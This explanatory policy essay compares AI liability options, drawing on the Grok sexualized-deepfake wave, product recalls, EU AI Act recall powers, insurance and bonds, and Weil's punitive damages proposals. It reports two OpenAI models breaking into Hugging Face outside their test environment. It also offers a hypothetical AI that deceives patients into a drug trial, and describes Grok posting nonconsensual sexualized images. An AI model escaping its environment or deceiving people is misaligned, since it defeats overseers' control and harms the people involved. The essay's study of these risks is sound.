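In September 2026, the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No FTC lawsuit under the act appears to have been made public. The agency may have had little reason to sue if platforms are complying, but it has not published figures that would show whether they are.

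### Millions of images in nine days

The largest known wave of sexual deepfakes came before the removal rule took effect. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, which xAI also owned. Users could reply to anybody's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Such requests were already common in late December 2025, and interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on December 31.

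Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

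The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, arrived at a higher figure, roughly three million sexualized images. It classified 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 from a slightly longer period as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million. Unlike the reporters, the center counted men and children as well as women, and it included people in swimwear.

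The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and from these estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the center classified every image correctly.

A third study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), mainly covers the days before the peak. It found that 53 percent of 20,000 images posted from December 25 to January 1 showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. Only 6 percent showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users.

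None of these studies could establish how many of the people depicted had consented. Many of the images would also fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because federal law defines an intimate image as one that shows nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini without her consent may have no right under the act to have the image removed.

### What xAI's changes stopped

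| Step | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| January 8: X limits Grok's image tools to paying users | Much of the flood on X | Requests from paying users, and free use of Grok's own website |
| January 14: X blocks requests to its Grok account for real people in revealing clothing | Most bikini images on X | Images in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and sexual images made privately in Grok's app and website |
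| Removal of posts | Further viewing of those posts | Posts that X missed, image files behind deleted posts, and copies that users had saved |

The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that after the January 8 change, anyone could still make such images on Grok's website without logging in. It says that limiting risky tools to paying users has some value, because those users are easier to trace, but warns that without other safeguards a company may simply be charging for abuse.

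Deleting posts was slower than blocking new requests. Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still on X on January 15. Some images still opened through a direct link after X had removed the post.

Suppose a state had sent X a notice on December 31 with a 60-day cure period. X restricted its Grok account on day 14, when every image in the two estimates already existed. If the state had accepted that restriction as a cure, X would have owed no penalty and had 46 days to spare.

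### Investigations and lawsuits

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Three days later it called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Compliance in mid-January therefore did not settle whether X had broken the law at the start of the month.

MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom can investigate X for hosting the images but not xAI for making them. Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share with one another. Katten explains that a chatbot can fall outside the act if it interacts only with its user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography.

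The case was still open on October 14, 2026, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had also found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, and reports that X fixed the problem immediately after hearing of it. Supporters of cure periods hope for quick repairs like this one, which X made without a right to cure.

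British law has a limit similar to the one in the Gwaltney pollution case, where citizens could not sue over a violation that had ended. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it in Britain only while the site is breaking the rules. Griffiths (2026), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in October that a site can comply again by blocking British users and later reopen to them. He asked for orders that would cover such sites, and suggested a power to demand temporary measures in urgent cases without going to court.

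California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The European Commission opened a case against X the same month.

People shown in the images have also sued. Hutchinson (November 2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* on plaintiffs who allege that Grok made nude images from photos taken of them as children and argue that the chatbot is directly responsible. xAI has sued a user over abusive images, according to Masnick and Bode (2026). If courts put all the blame on users, victims may recover little, since few users could pay large damages.

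### Reasons to act before launch

The 48-hour rule gives a host a strong reason to answer complaints but hardly any reason to prevent the images. Suppose 1 percent of the 1.8 million images led to valid requests under the act. X could owe about $956 million if it ignored all 18,000 requests and each counted as one violation, but it would owe nothing if it removed the images on time. Blocking the images in advance would then save X only the cost of handling the complaints, and might reduce its traffic. On January 6, X's head of product announced record engagement over the previous days but did not mention the images.

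A company that makes an image tool but hosts no images has no removal duty. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models on model-sharing sites, with nearly 15 million downloads. Of the more than 2,000 it examined in detail, 96 percent targeted women. Deleting an image does not stop people from using these models to make more.

The plaintiffs' argument against Grok would give xAI a financial reason to refuse requests for sexual deepfakes. If xAI is liable for creating an image, it owes damages even if X deletes the post an hour later. A safeguard also seems affordable, since X introduced one within two weeks. Many of the requests Bouchaud recorded were blunt, so a basic test before launch would probably have exposed the problem.

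Some legislatures have banned the tools instead. The Texas ban is too narrow to cover a general chatbot like Grok. Minnesota passed a broader ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the European Union agreed in May to add a ban on nudifier apps to its AI Act, starting in December 2026.

Such a ban is hard to write because the same software can edit a holiday photo and make a fake nude of a stranger. In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Mike Masnick condemns nudify apps but calls Minnesota's law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A narrower law could require makers to test their tools and block requests for fake nudes of real people, without restricting ordinary photo editing.

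### Wrongful takedowns

Fast removal can also suppress lawful speech. A platform that leaves up a reported image risks a penalty of $53,088, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from liability. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries about false complaints against trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech. Trump has said of the act, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

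One reply is that wrongly removing a lawful image is easier to reverse than leaving a deepfake up. A platform can restore the image next week, but it cannot withdraw a deepfake from everyone who has seen it. This justifies acting before all the facts are in, but not leaving lawful material offline. Even a short removal can do lasting harm if the image is part of a news story in the last days of an election campaign.

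Congress could have reduced this risk by copying two protections from copyright law. Under copyright law, the person who posted the material can contest a takedown, and anyone who knowingly lies in a notice can owe damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule has neither. Adding them would not slow the removal of a real deepfake, because the platform could take the image down first and hear the objection afterwards.

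The act also leaves much of the work to victims, who must search for their own images and start again whenever one reappears. Britain is moving some of that work to platforms. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. Such measures can catch a known image before the victim finds it again. But a faulty filter can also block many lawful images, so people need a quick way to appeal.

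Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with little pressure on companies close to the administration, particularly X. The act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests, so platforms face no penalty for missing the 48-hour deadline unless the FTC acts.

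## Product recalls: how much of a dangerous product comes back

The maker of a dangerous toaster has to reach units in thousands of homes, whereas a platform can delete a reported image from its own servers. American regulators have overseen product recalls since the 1970s, and their records show how much of a dangerous product companies can retrieve or repair after it is sold.

### The duty to report a defect

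The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for most household goods. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must "immediately inform" the agency if a product violates a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* sets the limit at 24 hours after the company obtains the information. A company that is truly uncertain may take a reasonable time to investigate before reporting.

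Reporting a defect does not commit a company to a recall. In a set of cases the CPSC analyzed in 2017, only 46 percent of reports led to one. If a recall is necessary, the company usually negotiates the terms with the agency. The company stops selling the product, notifies shops and customers, and offers a free repair, replacement or refund. The agency can also order a recall, but almost never does.

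The agency's Fast Track program is for companies that report a defect and are ready to start a recall within 20 working days. In return, the staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous, which spares the company an official document that injured customers could use against it. Like the EPA's audit policy, the program rewards companies that come forward, but it does not excuse a late report.

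Late reporting can lead to civil penalties and, if willful, to criminal charges. The Chinese appliance maker Gree has faced both. Prosecutors said that Simon Chu and Charley Loh, executives of Gree's American subsidiary, received several reports in September 2012 that its dehumidifiers could catch fire, and that they kept selling them for at least six months before telling the CPSC (CBS News, *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*). The Justice Department has linked the machines to more than 450 fires.

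Gree recalled its dehumidifiers several times, according to Claims Journal (2025). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025) lists the penalties for the delay in reporting the hazard: a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016, a $91 million settlement of criminal charges in 2021 and a $500,000 criminal fine for the American subsidiary in 2023. In June 2025, a judge sentenced two executives, Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Cooley's *First ever sentencing of corporate executives for failure to report* (2025) notes that both appealed.

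Under a Texas-style right to cure, Gree could have argued that it cured its failure to report by reporting. But a late report does not undo the six months in which people kept buying the machines, so the duty to report works only if a company can still be penalized after the recall. Prison terms also give managers a personal reason to speak up, which a fine on their employer may not. The delay limits deterrence, though, because the executives were sentenced almost thirteen years after the first warnings.

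The duty to report defects gives a company a strong reason to disclose them but only an indirect reason to prevent them. Prevention matters more if few recalled products are returned.

### Recall completion rates

At CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), agency official Carol Cave presented results from 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Companies had corrected about 65 percent of the products overall, but only about 6 percent of those already in buyers' hands. The overall figure is much higher because it includes goods in warehouses and shops, which a company can stop selling.

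The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) reports much higher completion rates for cars. By the fifth quarter of a recall, owners had brought in 61 percent of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2010 and 2022. The yearly average ranged from 52 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2022.

| Recalled products | Share corrected | Source |
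|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods, including unsold stock | 65% | CPSC, 2017 |
| Consumer goods in buyers' hands | 6% | CPSC, 2017 |
| – priced under $20 | 4% | CPSC, 2017 |
| – priced at $10,000 or more | 32% | CPSC, 2017 |
| – if the company could contact nearly all buyers directly | 50% | CPSC, 2017 |
| Cars from major manufacturers | 61% | NHTSA, 2025 |
| Cars up to three years old | 84% | NHTSA, 2025 |

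Much of the difference depends on whether the company knows who owns the product. Car makers have to write to owners by first-class mail, while the buyer of a cheap lamp may only learn of a recall by coming across a press release. When companies could contact nearly all their buyers directly, the rate for consumer goods came close to the rate for cars. Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, each covering about 200,000 devices, did especially well. The makers had their customers' details, and customers who ignored the recall risked being unable to call for help.

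Price matters too, because few people will pack up a $15 product to get their money back. Owners also take cars back to the dealer for routine service, at least while the cars are new. Delay makes owners less likely to respond. Manufacturers that offered a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect to NHTSA fixed roughly 80 percent of the cars, while those that took a year fixed roughly 50 percent.

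Even when a defect can kill, a recall can leave most of the products unrepaired. Takata airbags could explode and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. During the period NHTSA studied, Mercedes-Benz fixed 12 percent of its cars recalled for Takata airbags, compared with 70 percent in its other recalls. Many of the cars in the Takata recalls were old, and replacement airbags were scarce.

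Part of the gap between cars and other goods comes from how the agencies count. NHTSA leaves out vehicles that owners have scrapped or exported, while the CPSC cannot tell how many people threw a product away. Suppose a company recalls 100 toasters, 50 of which are already in a landfill, and gets six back. The CPSC's method gives 6 percent, and NHTSA's would give 12 percent. The CPSC's figure can also be too high, because it counts people who request a repair kit and never install it.

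More recently, the nonprofit Kids in Danger found that owners and companies had returned, repaired or destroyed 22 percent of the children's products recalled in 2022, according to WHIO-TV. That figure may include unsold stock, so it doesn't prove that families have become more responsive. People died after the recall announcement in three of the CPSC's 865 cases.

These rates make it very harmful to delay reporting a defect. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 dangerous heaters a month and waits six months to report the defect, it puts 60,000 more of them into homes. At a correction rate of 6 percent, about 56,000 of those never come back, though owners may throw some away. If the manufacturer had reported the defect and stopped sales at once, none of the 60,000 would have been sold.

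### Tesla's recall over the air

Software lets manufacturers repair a product without its owner doing anything. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because, according to its filing, the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Tesla sent the repair as a software update over the internet.

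By the end of March 2024, Tesla had updated 90 percent of the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, by the end of 2025. Hardly any recall of physical goods reaches a completion rate close to that.

But in April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and worrying results from the agency's own tests. Part of the repair took effect only if the owner switched it on, and the driver could easily switch it off. In one test with the cabin camera obscured, the agency found no difference in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

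Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the repair failed, because some drivers would have crashed anyway. To judge whether it failed, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion.

Another Tesla recall, of about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering, ended more simply. Tesla sent out software that reduced the strain on the circuit boards, which software can do more reliably than it can make a driver pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

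A cure therefore has to both reach the products and remove the danger. An update that reaches 99 percent of cars but removes only half of the danger prevents less harm than a repair that reaches 61 percent and removes all of it. For a software fix, the documents Texas requires as proof of a cure should include results from the same tests run before and after the change.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

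The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since August 2, 2025. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the European Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Rules for high-risk AI systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

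Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission may first hold what the act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The dialogue gives a cooperative company a chance to fix the problem, but the provider has no right to it, and the Commission can skip it in an emergency.

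The act defines recall for an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, but not for the model inside it. Recall means any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use, whereas withdrawal only stops further supply. If the Commission reads "recall the model" the same way, it can expect very different results for hosted and open-weight models.

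Recall works about as well for a hosted model as for any product, because the provider can switch the model off faster and more completely than Tesla could update its cars. But a provider will usually prefer to correct the model and keep it running, and the correction may not remove the danger. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a toxin, and the provider trains it to refuse. To check the fix, testers would have to repeat the original requests, rephrase them and try known tricks for getting around refusals. If business customers can still choose the old version, the fix depends on their choice, just as part of Tesla's repair depended on owners switching it on.

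Recalling an open-weight model is much harder. The act counts free distribution as supply if it is part of a commercial activity, so a company cannot avoid the rules by giving its weights away. The Commission could tell the company to take down its download page, ask other websites to remove copies, and warn known users. But the company has no register of who holds copies, as there is for vehicles, and strangers still had LLaMA's weights after Meta tried to contain them.

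The definition of a recall covers measures that *aim* to disable a system, so a company that did all this might legally have carried out a recall even if thousands of copies remained in use. That is fair to a company that can do no more, but the Commission should not treat such a recall as proof that the danger has passed.

Even a high completion rate would be a poor measure of the remaining risk from a recalled AI model. Returning 99 of every 100 faulty heaters should cut the number of fires by roughly 99 percent, but if 99 of every 100 people delete a dangerous model, the last person can still copy it for everybody else. Those who delete it are also likely to be careful users, such as hospitals that follow official warnings, while criminals who want the dangerous capability have good reason to keep it.

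The Commission also has to learn about a danger before it can ask for a recall. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the website Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. Some frontier AI laws now require developers to report such incidents.

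### Approval before sale

At the CPSC's workshop, acting chairman Ann Marie Buerkle said it was far better to keep an unsafe product off the market than to try to get it back. The United States takes this approach with medicines by barring companies from selling a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed trial evidence that it is safe and effective.

In 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries where it was on sale. Few American children were harmed, although some women had received samples from their doctors. A recall could have stopped further sales but could not have undone the birth defects the drug had already caused.

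Approval also delays good medicines. Trials take years, and the FDA then aims to decide on ordinary applications in about ten months and urgent ones in about six. If a drug would save 1,200 lives a year, 1,000 people it would have saved die during a ten-month review. Their families may never learn that a treatment existed, so regulators face less pressure over delays than over approving a harmful drug.

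For most consumer products, delaying sales for testing would do more harm than it prevented. Companies sell thousands of types of household goods, few of them are dangerous, and a refund or repair is usually enough to fix the problem. An agency that had to test every lamp before sale would need an enormous staff, and small manufacturers might give up while they waited.

The United States does not require advance approval for cars either, although they kill far more people than lamps do. NHTSA sets safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* credits safety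 standards, along with new designs and automation, with helping to cut the fatality rate by 80 percent over six decades. A government can therefore make a dangerous product much safer without approving each model in advance, but with cars, regulators could learn from crashes and recall the vehicles that caused them.

Publishing the weights of a powerful model is more like selling thalidomide than selling a lamp. Few companies do it, and they cannot reverse it. A regulator could require approval only for publishing weights and rely on its recall power for hosted models. The public could then use a hosted model while officials examined it, so the delay would be much less harmful than it is for a patient who cannot get an unapproved drug.

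However, a general-purpose AI model would be harder to examine than a drug. The FDA reviews a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything and modify it after release. Officials would have to test versions without safeguards as well as the one the developer submitted, and they could still miss a dangerous capability that somebody discovers a year later.

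## Insurance and bonds: money set aside before the harm

Approval before sale requires officials to judge whether a product is safe. A legislature can instead require proof that somebody will have the money to pay for the damage, which is easier to check. Such rules exist because a company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. A 1998 ruling by the U.S. Supreme Court allowed economists to measure this effect.

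### When parent companies owed less

American law makes the owners and operators of a toxic waste site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. If the owner is a subsidiary with few assets, its parent company may have to pay what the subsidiary can't. Federal appeals courts in seven regions used to hold parents liable fairly broadly, for example because they had the power to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A parent now normally pays only if it operated the site itself or abused the subsidiary's separate legal status.

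*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in those seven regions, where parent companies gained protection, with plants elsewhere, where parents already had it. The data came from the plants' reports to the EPA from 1994 to 2003 and covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the seven regions increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others.

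The plants did not measurably increase production, but they made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Akey and Appel found the effects mainly in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as the theory of the judgment-proof company predicts. The 5 to 9 percent increase in pollution is moderate, but other pollution rules still applied to these plants, so it does not show what would happen if parent companies' liability were the only restraint.

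### Fuel tanks: paying by risk

Cleaning up a large leak from an underground fuel tank can cost more than a small gas station will ever earn. In 1988, the EPA began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million in coverage per leak. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up their own funds, financed mainly by a gasoline tax. Every owner paid the same small fee, regardless of the tank's age.

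By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept the flat fee. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

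After the change, Michigan's average annual leak rate fell by 61 percent, from 6.51 to 2.56 per 100 facilities. The rate in Illinois fell by 46 percent, from 5.23 to 2.82, partly because federal equipment standards were getting stricter everywhere. Private insurance gave owners a reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that it reduced leaks by more than 20 percent relative to neighboring states, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

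Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to keep their premiums down. That would have been risky, because Michigan inspected at least 30 percent of facilities a year, checked tanks for leaks when owners removed them, and could impose a penalty of $11,000 a day for an unreported leak. A second study, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), also found that insurance lowered releases from tanks. It points out that a regulator can confirm that a firm has insurance more easily than it can check how well the firm manages its risks.

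The same pricing would change the decision of the developer with the poorly protected server. Insuring against a 3 percent annual chance of a $2 billion loss would cost about $60 million a year, before the insurer's expenses. With the $5 million safeguard, the premium would fall to about $20 million. Even a developer worth only $100 million would buy the safeguard, if it could afford to stay in business. If every developer paid the same fee, buying the safeguard would not reduce what this developer paid.

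### Coal mines: a promise is not a bond

A bond works best for damage that is certain to happen. A surface mine always tears up the land, so the 1977 mining act requires operators to post a reclamation bond before they get a permit. The bond must be large enough for the government to restore the land if the operator does not, and officials release it in stages as restoration progresses. The operator usually either pays a surety company to guarantee the money or puts up cash or other collateral.

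The act also lets regulators accept a self-bond, a company's own promise to pay, if the company's finances look strong enough. Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, relied heavily on self-bonds and filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Alpha had promised about $411 million for its mines in Wyoming. During Alpha's bankruptcy, the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million.

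The companies and their successors later replaced most of these promises with outside guarantees, so taxpayers avoided the worst outcome. But a self-bond loses its value when the government needs it. A financial test does not prevent this, because a company can pass in a good year and collapse when coal prices fall.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies they would own, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS. A law requiring insurance should not accept a captive that keeps its own risk, because it is little better than a self-bond. A captive does add money for victims if it passes its risk on to outside insurers.

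### Nuclear power: a shared pool and a cap

No utility could post a bond for the worst possible nuclear accident, and in the 1950s private insurers would not cover reactors at a price utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides money in layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor site buys private insurance, $500 million per site since 2024.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total.
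3. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure against the worst accidents, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear that cost. Defenders answer that a utility facing $100 billion in claims would go bankrupt anyway, while the pool gives victims money that a single operator might not have. The cap is a subsidy to the extent that operators could have paid more. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, but any such estimate depends on guesses about very rare accidents.

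A pool does less for prevention than for compensation. If ten AI developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, the one with the poorly protected server would pay $200 million. The $5 million safeguard would then save that developer only $4 million a year, so the developer would not buy it. The safeguard would save the other nine $36 million a year between them, so they would have good reason to insist on it, if they could find out it was missing.

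The Price-Anderson Act also relies on a federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. CSIS notes that the agency watches roughly a hundred reactors at known locations, which is much easier than watching AI models that many thousands of businesses use. Nuclear operators must still insure themselves and contribute to a pool in return for a cap on their liability, while the Illinois liability shield would have required neither from AI developers.

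### Gabriel Weil's proposals for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants AI companies to pay for the risks they create. The main parts of his plan, which he summarizes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, are strict liability, required insurance, and punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a risk of disaster.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, as the law already does for people who blast rock with dynamite. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts would probably not treat releasing a poorly understood model as a failure of care. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to reconsider that decision too.

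As the earlier example of the $200 million developer showed, strict liability alone can give a company that cannot pay a claim in full less reason to take care than negligence does. Required insurance would correct this by making an insurer's money available to pay the claim. Insurance also depends on liability, since a developer that nobody can sue has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably will not work without liability.

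Several recent bills rely on private auditors instead. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay those auditors, which would give them a reason to be lenient. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it has to pay the claims if it is too lenient. But that incentive doesn't extend to losses beyond what would bankrupt the insurer, and Weil accepts that public officials would still have to watch the most extreme risks.

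A developer should have to prove that it is insured before it releases a model or starts a risky training run. With a right to cure, it could go uninsured until it received a notice and then buy a policy. That would be too late for any harm already done, as with Lord Justice Slade's uninsured building.

### Making a near miss expensive

Some disasters would cost more than any developer and its insurer could pay. Weil would therefore charge the developer for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system has harmed only a few people, but its behavior shows that the developer released a model that deceives people to reach its goals.

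*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one victim's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*Cₚ* / *Cₜ*) × (*Eₚ* / *Eₐ*)

*N* is the expected damage from disasters too large to compensate. *Cₚ* is the victim's loss, and *Cₜ* is the total compensable loss that the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of disaster. It equals 1 if all the smaller accidents are of the same kind.

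Suppose a developer worth $5 billion releases a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million. But the developer can lose no more than $5 billion, so a lawsuit after the disaster would cost it only $50,000 on average. The model also has a 1 in 10 chance of deceiving trial patients and causing them $4 million of harm. Under the formula, the patients would receive $1 billion in punitive damages, because a 10 percent chance of paying $1 billion costs the developer $100 million on average.

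| What the developer does | Chance of the small accident | Punitive damages if it happens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Halves the risk of both the accident and the disaster | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Halves only the risk of the accident | 5% | $2 billion | $100 million |

A precaution that halves both risks is therefore worth up to $50 million to the developer, while one that prevents only small accidents saves it no punitive damages. The idea fails if small accidents are too rare. If the chance of one were 1 percent, the formula would require $10 billion, twice what the developer has. Weil acknowledges this limit. With 1,000 small accidents for every disaster, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the developer and its insurer could pay for. With only ten, the damages can cover very little of the worst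 risks.

American courts could not easily award such sums today. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. A legislature could change those rules, but it would have more trouble getting around the U.S. Supreme Court's view that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. In this example they are 250 times as high. A patient with a $1 million injury would also receive $250 million in punitive damages. Paying most of that money to the state would avoid the windfall without weakening the incentive.

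### Pricing what nobody can estimate

The calculation depends on knowing that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000. If one expert tells the jury the chance is 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the award could be $10 billion or $100 million. Weil suggests that researchers test what a model can do and how likely it is to do it, but he admits this work is unfinished.

Insurers can cover a risk without knowing its exact probability, as long as they can set a price they are willing to accept. Weil notes that they covered satellites before any had been lost and reactors before any had melted down. But AI losses are harder to bound than the loss of a satellite. CSIS lists payments and claims over false or unauthorized AI content ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A fault in one widely used model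 could also cause thousands of losses at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not making a claim in any given year.

Private insurance can also cover only so much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private markets could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, several hundred times as much. Required insurance can still reduce the risk of disasters too large to insure, because measures such as better protection of model weights help against those as well as smaller ones.

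Criminal misuse is a harder problem for the plan. Under strict liability, a hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but it would still have to show which model its attackers had used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will struggle to price criminal misuse, as they have with cyberattacks. If victims can rarely trace an attack to a stolen model, the insurer will rarely pay, and the premium will not reflect the danger.

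Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. This argument seems most persuasive when the victims are also customers, who may pay for the insurance through higher prices. It seems less persuasive for a hospital attacked with a stolen model, since the hospital may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

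### Insurers pull back

While Weil and others were proposing to require AI insurance, many insurers were excluding AI from their policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. By September, the exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

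CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting insurance. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in coverage, far less than the claims against it.

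If nobody sells the required insurance, the requirement becomes a ban. Weil accepts that a developer may have to slow down if its practices make insurance too expensive. But if insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they may refuse everybody, and then a developer gains nothing by being careful. Some specialist insurers are trying to make that distinction. Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI before it covers them, and Munich Re tested an AI mortgage tool before insuring its performance.

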